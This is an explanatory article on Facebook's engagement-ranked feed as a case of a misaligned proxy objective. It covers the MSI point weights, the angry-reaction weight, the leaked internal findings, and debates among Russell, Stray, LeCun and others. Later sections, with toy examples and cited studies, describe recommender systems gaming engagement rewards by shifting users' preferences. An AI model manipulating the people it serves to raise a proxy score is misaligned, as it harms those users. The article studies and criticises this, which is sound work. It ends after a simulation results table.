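# Facebook's engagement-optimized feed as an example of a misaligned objective

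## What Facebook's feed was built to maximize

Facebook's feed is the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens the social network. Software orders the posts separately for each of more than two billion users by scoring every post that the user might see, a process called feed ranking. The software is a type of recommender system, which selects or orders items such as posts or videos for a user. Writers on AI safety often cite Facebook's feed as an example of a misaligned objective already in use. They say that the company built software to optimize for something measurable, that the software did so very effectively, and that people ended up worse off.

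Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why nearly every platform came to optimize for it. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented users who come back, or even something civic, but these goals don't help software choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can measure how that single choice affects revenue or happiness a year later. Clicks and comments can be measured immediately, so engagement serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of the goal its designers or users care about. Engagement is also close to what the company sells. Another essay from the Institute points out that session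 length, engagement and return visits represent the attention that platforms offer to advertisers.

A proxy does no harm while it moves together with the real goal. When the two diverge, the system is misaligned, meaning that what it is built or trained to pursue differs from what the people it affects want or benefit from. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, gives a reason to expect this. It holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems aim at it. A long comment is decent evidence of a worthwhile exchange as long as nobody is trying to produce long comments. Once software ranks the posts of billions of people by expected comments, and publishers notice, many of the comments counted come from quarrels.

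### How a post gets its score

Facebook launched News Feed in 2006 and began ordering it by algorithm in 2011. *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms* (Piccardi and Saveski, 2025) gives the original formula as the user's affinity with the poster, multiplied by a weight for the type of item and divided by the item's age.

The later system uses machine learning. Facebook (2021) described it in an engineering post by following an imaginary user, Juan. When Juan opens the app, the system gathers everything his friends, Groups and Pages have shared since his last visit, along with older posts he hasn't seen and some he has seen that his friends have since started discussing. The average user has more than 1,000 of these candidate posts a day. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Neural networks then estimate the probability that Juan will like each remaining post, comment on it, share it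 and so on. For each post, the system multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds up the results, then sorts the posts by their totals. A final pass adds some variety, so that Juan doesn't see one video after another.

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and w(like) is how much a like counts toward the post's score. A weight can be negative, so that a high probability that the user will hide the post lowers its score.

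Machine learning models estimate how likely a user is to take each action, and people at the company decide how to set the weights. The weights define the objective, so two platforms with identical prediction models and different weights would run very different feeds. Better prediction doesn't fix bad weights, because it only finds the high-scoring posts more reliably. Facebook says it sets the weights with the help of surveys that ask people whether a post was worth their time or an interaction felt meaningful. Its stated goal is long-term value for the user, and it uses the predicted actions as a proxy for that value.

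### The 2018 change and its two motives

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its feed ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. Publishers and businesses would lose space as a result.

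Facebook's stated reason was well-being. A month earlier, *Hard Questions*, by company researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017), had reviewed the evidence on passive use (scrolling and reading) and active use (messaging and commenting among friends). In one experiment, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In a study by the company and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, users who wrote to or heard from others more on Facebook reported feeling less lonely, less depressed and better supported. Two findings in the review fit poorly with the change that followed. The benefits in the Carnegie Mellon study depended on one-on-one exchanges and were stronger between close friends. In a separate study, people who liked twice as many posts as the average person reported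 worse mental health, though the causes were unclear.

The other motive, to reverse a decline in engagement, came out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked a large set of internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz in The Wall Street Journal, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, while original posts by ordinary users had been falling for years. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In a training video, one employee gave both motives, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and adding, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Both motives may have been sincere. Zuckerberg told the public to expect a fall in time spent, and it did fall. The change was both an attempted repair,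 as the researcher Jonathan Stray treated it in 2020, and an attempt to get the comments back.

Facebook staff built the new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), in little more than a month, according to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also analyzed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more original posts people would write in response. MSI's weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which is different from how much it benefited them.

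These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invite | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five tokens (roughly, words). Shares and messages also qualified if they included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

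These points may not match the weights in the live ranking formula as closely as many retellings suggest. Hagey and Horwitz describe them as an internal system for measuring the change's success. In their Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) write that the ranking algorithm itself treated an emoji reaction as worth five likes, and Narayanan writes in his essay that Facebook optimizes for MSI. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a company that judges its ranking by MSI will tune the ranking to raise MSI. But the point table can't have been the whole formula. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred and a few posts reached a billion, whereas a user who reacted to a post, commented on it and reshared it with a remark would generate 65 points. The scores used in ranking must have been on another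 scale or included other terms, and probably both. For example, live video could carry a weight of up to 600. Facebook has also said that the weights differ from person to person. The points are best read as a guide to what the company wanted more of, and in roughly what proportions.

### A worked example

The probabilities below are made up, and the example assumes the leaked point values were the weights used in the live feed. Two posts are candidates for one user's feed, a family photo and a divisive political post.

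| Predicted action | Family photo | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|
| Like (1 point) | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Reaction (5 points) | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 (angry) |
| Significant comment (30 points) | 0.01 × 30 = 0.30 | 0.04 × 30 = 1.20 |
| Score | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the divisive post still scores much higher. Setting the angry reaction to zero lowers the post's score by only 0.25, to 1.25, because most of the score comes from comments, which the formula counts the same whether or not they are kind. Even then, the value of a comment would have to drop from 30 points to about 8 before the photo scored higher.

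If the divisive post came from a stranger, the 0.3 multiplier would cut its score to 0.45 and the photo would rank higher instead. A comment to a friend who had reshared the same post would presumably avoid that reduction, which is one reason to examine reshares closely.

### What staff found

Some of what followed was what the company had hoped for. Content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than material from distant acquaintances, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. The fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a 2019 research note that judged MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, revenue among them. (The note also counted a rise in time spent looking at the feed, which is hard to square with the Journal's report of less time on the platform, unless the two used different measures.)

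Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were going viral while its posts about self-care and animals struggled to spread. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and so had a motive to complain, but an internal Facebook analysis that November gave his point some support. Posts linking to BuzzFeed tended to get more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains.

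Political parties gave similar accounts. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm change. Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks but used what worked. These claims come from the parties themselves, which have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their tone. Still, they fit Goodhart's law better than the rest of the record does, because the people making the posts say they changed them to suit the measure.

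Outside data are consistent with this. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) covered figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in which engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and "angry" was the top reaction to political content. These figures don't establish the cause, since, according to the article, such content might have risen without any algorithmic boost.

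Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company has an integrity team to find and limit the damage. His answer comes close to conceding that people exploited the ranking, but disputes how much it matters. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, about what kinds of post the new ranking favoured.

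The memos also call for caution. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that press coverage, including its own, had been naive about the role of posts on the company's internal message board. A note there is often one employee's analysis, which colleagues may dispute. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", in which an employee argued that ranking cheapens friendship on the platform. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

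### The angry reaction

The best-known detail in the leak is that the feed counted an angry reaction as five likes. Before the launch, an employee asked whether weighting reactions so heavily would fill the feed with controversy, and a colleague replied that it was possible. By 2019, data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook cut the weight to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September.

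Reason (2021) objected that the coverage had played down how "love" importantly got the same extra weight and was used far more, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million for "angry". At five points each, love would have added about 25 times as much to the metric as anger did. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook singled out rage, but the weighting was still flawed, because ranking compares individual posts and the angry reactions clustered on the bad ones. When Facebook set the weight for "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active. Facebook took about three years to fix the proxy and, in this instance, lost nothing measurable by doing so.

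### Downstream MSI

Facebook's ranking system raised a post's score if it predicted that people would comment on the post or share it as it travelled down a chain of reshares. Staff called this prediction "downstream MSI". Like the other predictions in the formula, it was multiplied by a weight, but it concerned what other people would do after the user passed the post on. An internal plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, treats downstream MSI as a model with its own value in live ranking. This is the clearest documentary link between the MSI metric and the order of posts in actual feeds.

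Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The integrity team wanted to apply it more broadly, partly because the classifier that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed the broader change to Zuckerberg and wrote up the meeting in April 2020. According to her write-up, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

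Facebook was therefore judging fixes for MSI's faults by their effect on MSI. It had publicly introduced the metric as a stand-in for well-being, yet two years later a measure against misinformation had to avoid lowering it. But in August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

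### What the ranking aims at now

*Facebook Feed AI system*, a description which Meta updated in June 2026, describes much the same procedure as the 2021 engineering post, including the shortlist of about 500. Meta says that the system predicts what a user will find "most valuable and relevant", and later that its models help select the content the user is "most likely to engage with". The predictions it lists include whether the user will scroll past a post, skip a video, open something full screen or follow a link off Facebook, and how long they will stay on the other site.

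In a longer, undated explanation, Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models and groups the main ones by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The top group includes predictions of how likely a user is to click on a post, share it, spend time viewing it or interact with it "meaningfully", which combines comments, likes, reactions, reshares and viewing time. It also includes a prediction of how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which is similar to downstream MSI. The prediction that draws on surveys, whether the user will find a post worth their time, is in the next group down. A predicted angry reaction now counts against a post.

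Facebook has also relaxed its 2018 emphasis on friends and family. Feeds now include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* ranks using signals such as how the user has engaged with similar content. Meta maintains that its overall goal is to make the app valuable to people in the long term. It does not publish the weights it gives to each prediction, so outsiders can list what the system predicts but can't tell how much a survey answer counts compared with a minute of viewing.

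## What Russell, Stray and the Center for Humane Technology argue

Stuart Russell, Jonathan Stray and the Center for Humane Technology made their arguments about social media before Frances Haugen's leak in 2021, so they had to rely on the platforms' public statements and the apparent effects on users. All three think that feeds optimized for the wrong goal can do harm, but they disagree about the cause. Russell blames the way engineers build AI, Stray blames a poor choice of metric that a company can correct, and the Center blames the technology business's incentives.

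### Russell: changing the user to get the click

Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is mainly about machines much more capable than any that existed when it came out, and social media appears in the first chapter as a small preview of the danger. His general complaint is against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. The argument about social media runs roughly as follows:

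1. Companies typically design the algorithms that select content to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item.
2. An algorithm can raise click-through by showing people what they already like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict.
3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
4. An algorithm that learns from reward will learn to do whatever raises the reward, and that includes altering the user's mind.
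5. So these algorithms push people toward extremes, although nobody asked them to.

Russell says the consequences of engagement-optimizing feed algorithms include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He adds that these algorithms are not very intelligent, and that a more intelligent one with an equally bad objective would do more harm.

A feed algorithm can get more clicks from users whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose a feed has ten posts available and room to show one. Anna would click on any of the ten with a probability of 0.2, while Ben would certainly click on two of them and never on the other eight. Each would click on two posts on average if shown all ten. But an algorithm with accurate estimates of these probabilities would get a click from Ben every time and from Anna one time in five.

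The third premise is weaker. Russell supports it mostly by remarking that it is hard to imagine what a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. But someone who opens every story about one football club is as predictable as any extremist, so even if an algorithm did make people more predictable, it could do so in many ways unrelated to politics.

Russell also limits the fourth premise in an endnote. He writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns from past examples to predict what a user will do, may not change users at all unless a company combines it with A/B testing (trying different versions on different users). Reinforcement learning algorithms, he adds, will change users if they track the user's state or history. Facebook describes a ranking system in which models predict actions and people set the weights, which looks more like supervised learning. If so, Russell's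 argument applies to Facebook mainly through the experiments its staff use to decide which changes to keep.

The passage doesn't name Facebook. The book's index lists two pages for the company, one about efforts to flag false content and the other about the leading investors in AI. Facebook's score also wasn't a pure click-through objective, since it rewarded actions such as comments and reshares. That difference doesn't refute the argument, because a feed that rewards comments would gain just as much from users whose comments are easy to predict. But the pressure on users, if there is any, might push them in a different direction than Russell expects.

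Later in the book Russell explains why a machine would try to change people's preferences. It could get people to behave differently by changing their circumstances, for example by paying them, but that is expensive. Changing what they want is easier for a machine that is in contact with them for hours every day. The machine doesn't need malice or even understanding to do this, and Russell says that the algorithms optimizing click-through "do not even know in any meaningful sense that humans exist". He distinguishes preference change from preference update, in which someone learns more about what they wanted all along. He thinks machines couldn't follow a rule against influencing preferences, since even a useful household robot would probably influence its owner's. He suggests instead that machines learn which ways of being changed people find acceptable.

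Russell has since repeated the claim. In a Guardian interview, *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021), he argued that algorithms manipulate users to make their behavior more predictable, which raises click revenue. He was more cautious in an undated interview with the World Economic Forum. Asked how AI drives polarization, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the relevant data private and even Facebook's oversight board can't see it. This answer is hard to reconcile with the confidence of the 2019 passage, and it is better supported.

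### Stray: an attempted repair

Stray (2020) treats Facebook as partly an encouraging precedent. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* presents Facebook and YouTube as two cases in which a large platform appears to have changed what its system optimizes for the sake of well-being. Stray worked at the Partnership on AI, whose donors include Facebook and Google, and states in the article that neither company funded it. Stray's April 2020 blog post for the Partnership on AI, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, makes much of the same case and discloses the same donors.

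Stray reconstructed the Facebook case from public posts and an earnings call, without inside information. Facebook told investors it would measure meaningful social interactions by asking a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful. It made this metric a goal for its product teams. Engineers then trained a model to predict whether a post would lead to a meaningful interaction, and added the prediction to the ranking score. The process did not include well-being itself, because Facebook doesn't observe it in people's lives.

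Stray cites Facebook's estimate that it had reduced time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, as evidence that the new objective had a real effect. Facebook gave investors this figure for the last quarter of 2017, when it had updated its video recommendations and made "other quality changes". It didn't announce the new feed ranking until January 2018, though the reduction is often attributed to that change. In his blog post, Stray specifies that the figure concerns video and not the News Feed.

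YouTube had a similar experience when it stopped recommending trashy tabloid-style videos. Watch time fell by half a percent, then recovered within three months and ended up higher. Stray concludes that companies will sometimes accept less engagement for social ends, and that doing so won't always cost them money in the long run.

The article is also critical of both companies. Stray found no record that either had consulted the people it meant to benefit, and neither had published an evaluation of the results. In Facebook's case, the link between meaningful interactions and well-being was theoretical, inferred from earlier research on active and passive use. Both companies also aimed at the well-being of individuals, which can miss harm to a city or a particular group. Stray proposes a process that would do better:

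1. Identify the community that the system affects, and involve it.
2. Choose a useful measure of that community's well-being.
3. Judge the team that runs the system by this measure, build it into the algorithm's objective, or do both.
4. Evaluate what happens to people, and adapt.

The article's conclusion adds that companies should be transparent throughout, so that communities can take part and hold them to account.

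The leak a year later provided much of the information Stray lacked. Stray understood MSI as a count of interactions that people reported as meaningful, but in practice it was a points system that partly reflected what kept people posting. Stray also presumed that meaningful social interactions had increased, but in Facebook's own surveys many users felt that their feeds had got worse. The leak reflected better on Facebook's efforts to consult users. The company had asked them what kinds of feedback they valued, though not what the feed should aim for.

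*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* also contrasts a metric that Facebook introduced in the name of well-being with the continuing harms described in the leaked files. Stray's reconstruction was therefore too generous, but the criticisms have held up well. Facebook had in fact evaluated the change, but it kept the findings to itself and was slow to act on them.

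Russell's book contains an objection to this kind of repair. He lists "higher scores on regular user happiness surveys" among the harmless-looking goals that could go wrong, because a machine might achieve it by changing people's expectations. Stray partly agrees, and warns in the blog post that optimizing only for survey answers is likely to fail in predictable ways. Stray proposes to keep revising the metric, which works only if the people in charge are willing to do so.

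### The Center for Humane Technology: competition for attention

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. Both appear in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary-drama that began streaming on Netflix on September 9, 2020, according to Adgully's *Facebook’s 7-point rebuttal to ‘The Social Dilemma’*. The film's director, Jeff Orlowski, told an interviewer that the apps "were designed to get us to come back", according to TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*.

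The Center argues that companies make money from attention, and that competition for it rewards products that exploit human weaknesses. Companies therefore build such products, which harm users and society. Facebook is a prominent example, but the argument would apply to any company in the same position. Replacing one metric with another wouldn't be enough, because the same competitive pressure would shape the replacement.

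The history of MSI gives the Center's argument some support, since Facebook adopted the metric partly to reverse a fall in engagement. But the fear of losing users also led the company to cut back on passive video. Commercial pressure can favor well-being when users notice the harm and have alternatives. The Center's argument is strongest for harms that users don't notice or that fall on other people.

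*The AI Dilemma*, from the Center for Humane Technology, describes how the group extended the argument to generative AI in a March 2023 talk. The Center presented social media as humanity's first contact with AI and recognized "familiar patterns" in the development of newer systems, including competitive pressure and business models that exploit human vulnerabilities. The argument it carries over from Facebook is therefore about incentives, and would apply even to a product that had no feed and ranked nothing.

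Facebook answered the film in early October 2020 with *What The Social Dilemma Gets Wrong*, which says that the filmmakers relied on people who had left the companies years earlier and ignored the work already under way on many of the problems. It compares Facebook's algorithms to those of dating apps, Amazon, Uber and Netflix itself. The film shows the algorithm as three people watching a user and choosing what will keep him hooked. Facebook replied that "portraying algorithms as 'mad'" suits conspiracy documentaries, as quoted in The Quint's *Here’s What Facebook Said About Netflix Docu ‘The Social Dilemma’*. This complaint is fair, because a weighted sum of predictions has no wish to hook anyone, and viewers could easily conclude that it does.

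The company's main factual defense was that it didn't reward its News Feed teams for increasing time spent. It pointed to the 2018 ranking change, which it said had cut 50 million hours a day, according to Next TV's *Facebook Calls ‘Fake News’ on Netflix’s ‘The Social Dilemma’*. But Facebook had given investors the same figure for 2017, before that change. The company also left out what it did reward. A team that isn't rewarded for time spent can still have a strong incentive to increase comments and reshares, and six months before offering this defense, Zuckerberg had declined to launch a measure against misinformation if it materially reduced MSI.

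### LeCun's answer to Russell

Russell had already argued about Facebook with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. In September 2019, LeCun and Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), a Scientific American article, that intelligence doesn't bring with it a drive to dominate. The article set off a long public thread on Facebook, which is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Much of the thread concerned an imaginary robot that would kill to fetch coffee. LeCun thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards.

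Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave click-through maximization in social media as an example. LeCun answered that such problems "have nothing to do with AI per se". He saw them as matters of law, economics and policy, about how to give companies objectives that serve the common good. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing click-through several years earlier and had stopped using time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. He added that it had also acted against clickbait and favored posts shared by friends.

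Russell thought this proved his point. In his view, Facebook had dropped the objective because it was wrong, after putting it into a system that was "not super-smart" but extremely powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day. He assumed that the new objective was still fixed. He also said of the system that "we cannot switch it off", because it belonged to a corporation that maximizes profit.

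LeCun called the Facebook story unremarkable because people correct bad side effects as they appear, much as societies revise their laws. He suggested that he and Russell agreed on a good deal, including that nobody can foresee everything an objective will lead to and that people must therefore be able to update it. They disagreed about the risk that someone would accidentally build a dangerously powerful system whose objective could no longer be changed. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, raised a concern that fell between their positions. He argued that as systems and organizations grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

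The leaked documents make LeCun's account of correction seem too simple. By the time of this exchange, Facebook's data scientists had found serious faults in the new objective, and the company took another year to stop rewarding angry reactions. Meta also lists clicks and viewing time among the predictions for its feed today. But Russell's reply proves less than he thought. A company's decision to drop an objective shows that it was dissatisfied with it, but doesn't establish the distinctive claim in Russell's book, that the algorithm changed people's preferences.

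### A commercial fault or an AI fault?

A simpler form of LeCun's objection is that the feed did what Facebook wanted, which was to collect attention the company could sell. When a factory pollutes at a profit, its machines haven't malfunctioned. By the same reasoning, Facebook's feed needs regulation, and we can learn little from it about AI alignment.

Whether this objection is right depends partly on whose wishes count. If misalignment means a gap between what a system pursues and what is good for the people it affects, the owner's satisfaction doesn't show that the system is aligned. If only the designers' intentions count, the feed was misaligned only where it produced results Facebook didn't want, and there are examples of both wanted and unwanted results. When the company stopped counting angry reactions, users were as active as before, so the weight it had given those reactions looks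 like a simple design error. But the objection fits the decision about downstream MSI well, because management knowingly put the metric first.

Russell treats the corporation as another machine with a fixed objective, and in the 2019 thread he described fossil fuel companies this way. According to the World Socialist Movement's brief summary of his 2021 BBC lectures, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he said it is silly to blame corporations for maximizing profit because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". He also argues in the book that a better motive wouldn't be enough, and imagines a machine that gives everyone tumors so that it can test cures for cancer faster.

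This answer concedes much of the argument to LeCun, because law is an obvious remedy if the corporation is the misaligned machine. Russell responded in the thread that a government can measure and tax pollution, but can't easily put a price on the manipulation of what people want. He would rather engineers avoid reinforcement learning with fixed objectives in any system that deals with people.

Stray's article more usefully treats the optimizer as people and algorithms together. MSI was a number that both tried to raise, as a target for managers and an objective for software. The choice of target also affects more than the ranking formula. Managers judged on well-being might abandon personalized ranking and show posts in chronological order, which no ranking algorithm would do by itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms likewise argues that many faults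 people blame on either human behavior or algorithms come from both. It gives the example of American politicians becoming less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

On this view, commerce and software each explain part of the result. A newspaper editor who needs sales will chase attention without an algorithm, and a public broadcaster with no competitors could still do harm by ranking its stories by clicks. Facebook combined the commercial motive with software that could act on it separately for each of two billion people. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that although companies usually choose their ranking metrics for profit, Facebook's history shows that engineers have little control over the outcome once users adapt to what the algorithm rewards.

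Stray also writes that people are always supervising systems like Facebook's and are "free to change the objective function as needed", and gives this as a reason to worry less about them than about the machines Russell imagines. Facebook did have this freedom. It repeatedly cut the weight of the angry reaction, and nothing in the software prevented it from doing so.

The resistance came from the organization. People who are judged by a metric have a reason to protect it, and in Stray's process they are judged by it in the third step, just before they have to revise it in the fourth if it does harm. Outside pressure could help, so Stray wants companies to involve the community and publish their findings. Facebook adopted the metric without doing much of either.

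## Whether the algorithm changes what users want or misreads it

Russell claims that what a feed shows its users changes what they want, which is a preference shift. People often confuse this with the milder complaint that feeds show people things they click on and later regret. That complaint describes a misreading, in which users' wants stay the same but the system infers them wrongly because clicks record impulse as well as considered judgment. Asking users what they value can correct a misreading, but it does much less about a preference shift, since someone whose wants have changed to suit the feed will report being happy with it.

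### How a system could gain by changing its users

Suppose a system shows a user one item at a time. The user's state is everything about them that affects what they do next, including their tastes, what they have already seen and which accounts they follow. The system's reward is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if they don't. Each item can also change the user's state, which affects later clicks.

A short-sighted system shows whichever item has the highest probability of a click now. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize the total reward over time:

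total = P(click 1) + P(click 2) + … + P(click T)

Only a system that maximizes total clicks over time can gain by showing an item that gets fewer clicks now but makes the user click more later. In an invented example, users click on moderate items 50% of the time and on extreme items 40% of the time, but seeing one extreme item raises later clicks on extreme items to 80%. If the system shows two items, it can choose among four sequences.

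| First item, then second | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Moderate, moderate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Moderate, extreme | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Extreme, moderate | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Extreme, extreme | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

The short-sighted system shows two moderate items, for an expected 1.0 clicks. Planning for both steps leads the system to show two extreme items instead, which raises the expected clicks to 1.2.

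A jump from 40% to 80% is implausibly large, but over a longer period a much smaller increase can still raise total clicks. The later click rate on extreme items has to exceed 60% with two steps, but only 51% with eleven, provided the change lasts. The training would work the same way whether the user had acquired a new taste or merely discovered an old one. Russell cares about this distinction, but the reward doesn't depend on it.

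### Which kind of system Facebook ran

Facebook has publicly described its feed as built on predictions of users' immediate actions. Downstream MSI predicted further ahead, but it predicted other people's reactions to a post, not how the post changed the user.

Facebook used reinforcement learning for notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the platform the company built to do this. The older notification system used the same kind of formula as the feed, and missed effects that appeared long after the decision to send. The new system uses features of the person and the candidate notification as its state, and either sends the notification or drops it. It receives a reward for activity on Facebook and a small penalty for each notification it sends. It estimates the long-run value of both choices and sends the notification if the value of sending is higher by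 a large enough margin. Facebook retrained the system daily on tens of millions of examples, and for certain types of notification the system significantly increased activity and meaningful interactions.

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. One check looks for a feature of the state that depends on the system's actions and also predicts reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that if nothing in the current state helps predict the next one, reinforcement learning adds nothing over an ordinary score. So Facebook's engineers were looking for problems in which the system's choices affected the user's later behavior. This condition can let a system increase its reward by shifting users' preferences, but it is broad, and the relevant feature could be as innocent as how recently a person opened the app.

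Gauci and colleagues don't list the features or report using Horizon to rank the feed, but they do say that many groups within Facebook were using or exploring the platform. One of their other examples suggests a harmless source of the gains. The system learned to identify which people who run Facebook pages would stay active with the help of notifications, which doesn't require changing what anyone wants.

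### Selection by experiment

A short-sighted ranking model could still change what users want if something outside the model selects for that effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Like Russell, they note that a system can score better by making its users easier to predict. They call this incentive hidden when it exists but doesn't affect the learner, which may happen if the learner never sees the later consequences of its choices.

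The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. They tested it on a simple prediction task in which a deliberately wrong guess about one number made another number easier to predict later. Ordinary learners didn't exploit this, but learners trained with the outer loop often did, even though the objective was the same. In a toy news recommender, the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

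A company that tries out versions of its feed on different users and keeps the ones with the best results is running its own outer loop. This makes sense of Russell's endnote about A/B testing, and Facebook's staff did judge ranking changes by their effect on MSI. But the comparison has limits. A test can only reward a version for changing users if the change improves the results before the test ends, so a two-week experiment selects for effects that appear within two weeks. Krueger and colleagues also built drift into their recommender, so their result shows how much the outer loop increased it, but not whether real people drift in this way.

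In 2021, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff questioned whether any existing system changed its users, though he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated one would. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so the gains from doing so would probably be lost in noise and outweighed by the gains from matching people's current tastes. He also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel will predictably click on its next video, but may have the same tastes as before.

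The argument about noise is weaker for a company of Facebook's size. Suppose a new version of the feed raises a later click rate from 50% to 51%. If each person makes one decision about whether to click, an experiment needs roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, which is a tiny share of Facebook's users. The rest of the objection is stronger. Engineers who can gain more by predicting current tastes better have little need for subtle effects on future ones. And if an experiment did find such an effect, they couldn't tell from it whether people's tastes had changed or only their information.

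### Preference shifts in simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, tried to measure shifts in users' preferences before a recommender goes live. Their method trains a model to infer how tastes change from records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how the same users' tastes would change under a new recommender.

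Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true tastes to check the method, so they used simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and all the users started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes moved to either of two other regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximize total engagement over time. They scored the items users chose by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed under a random feed.

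| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

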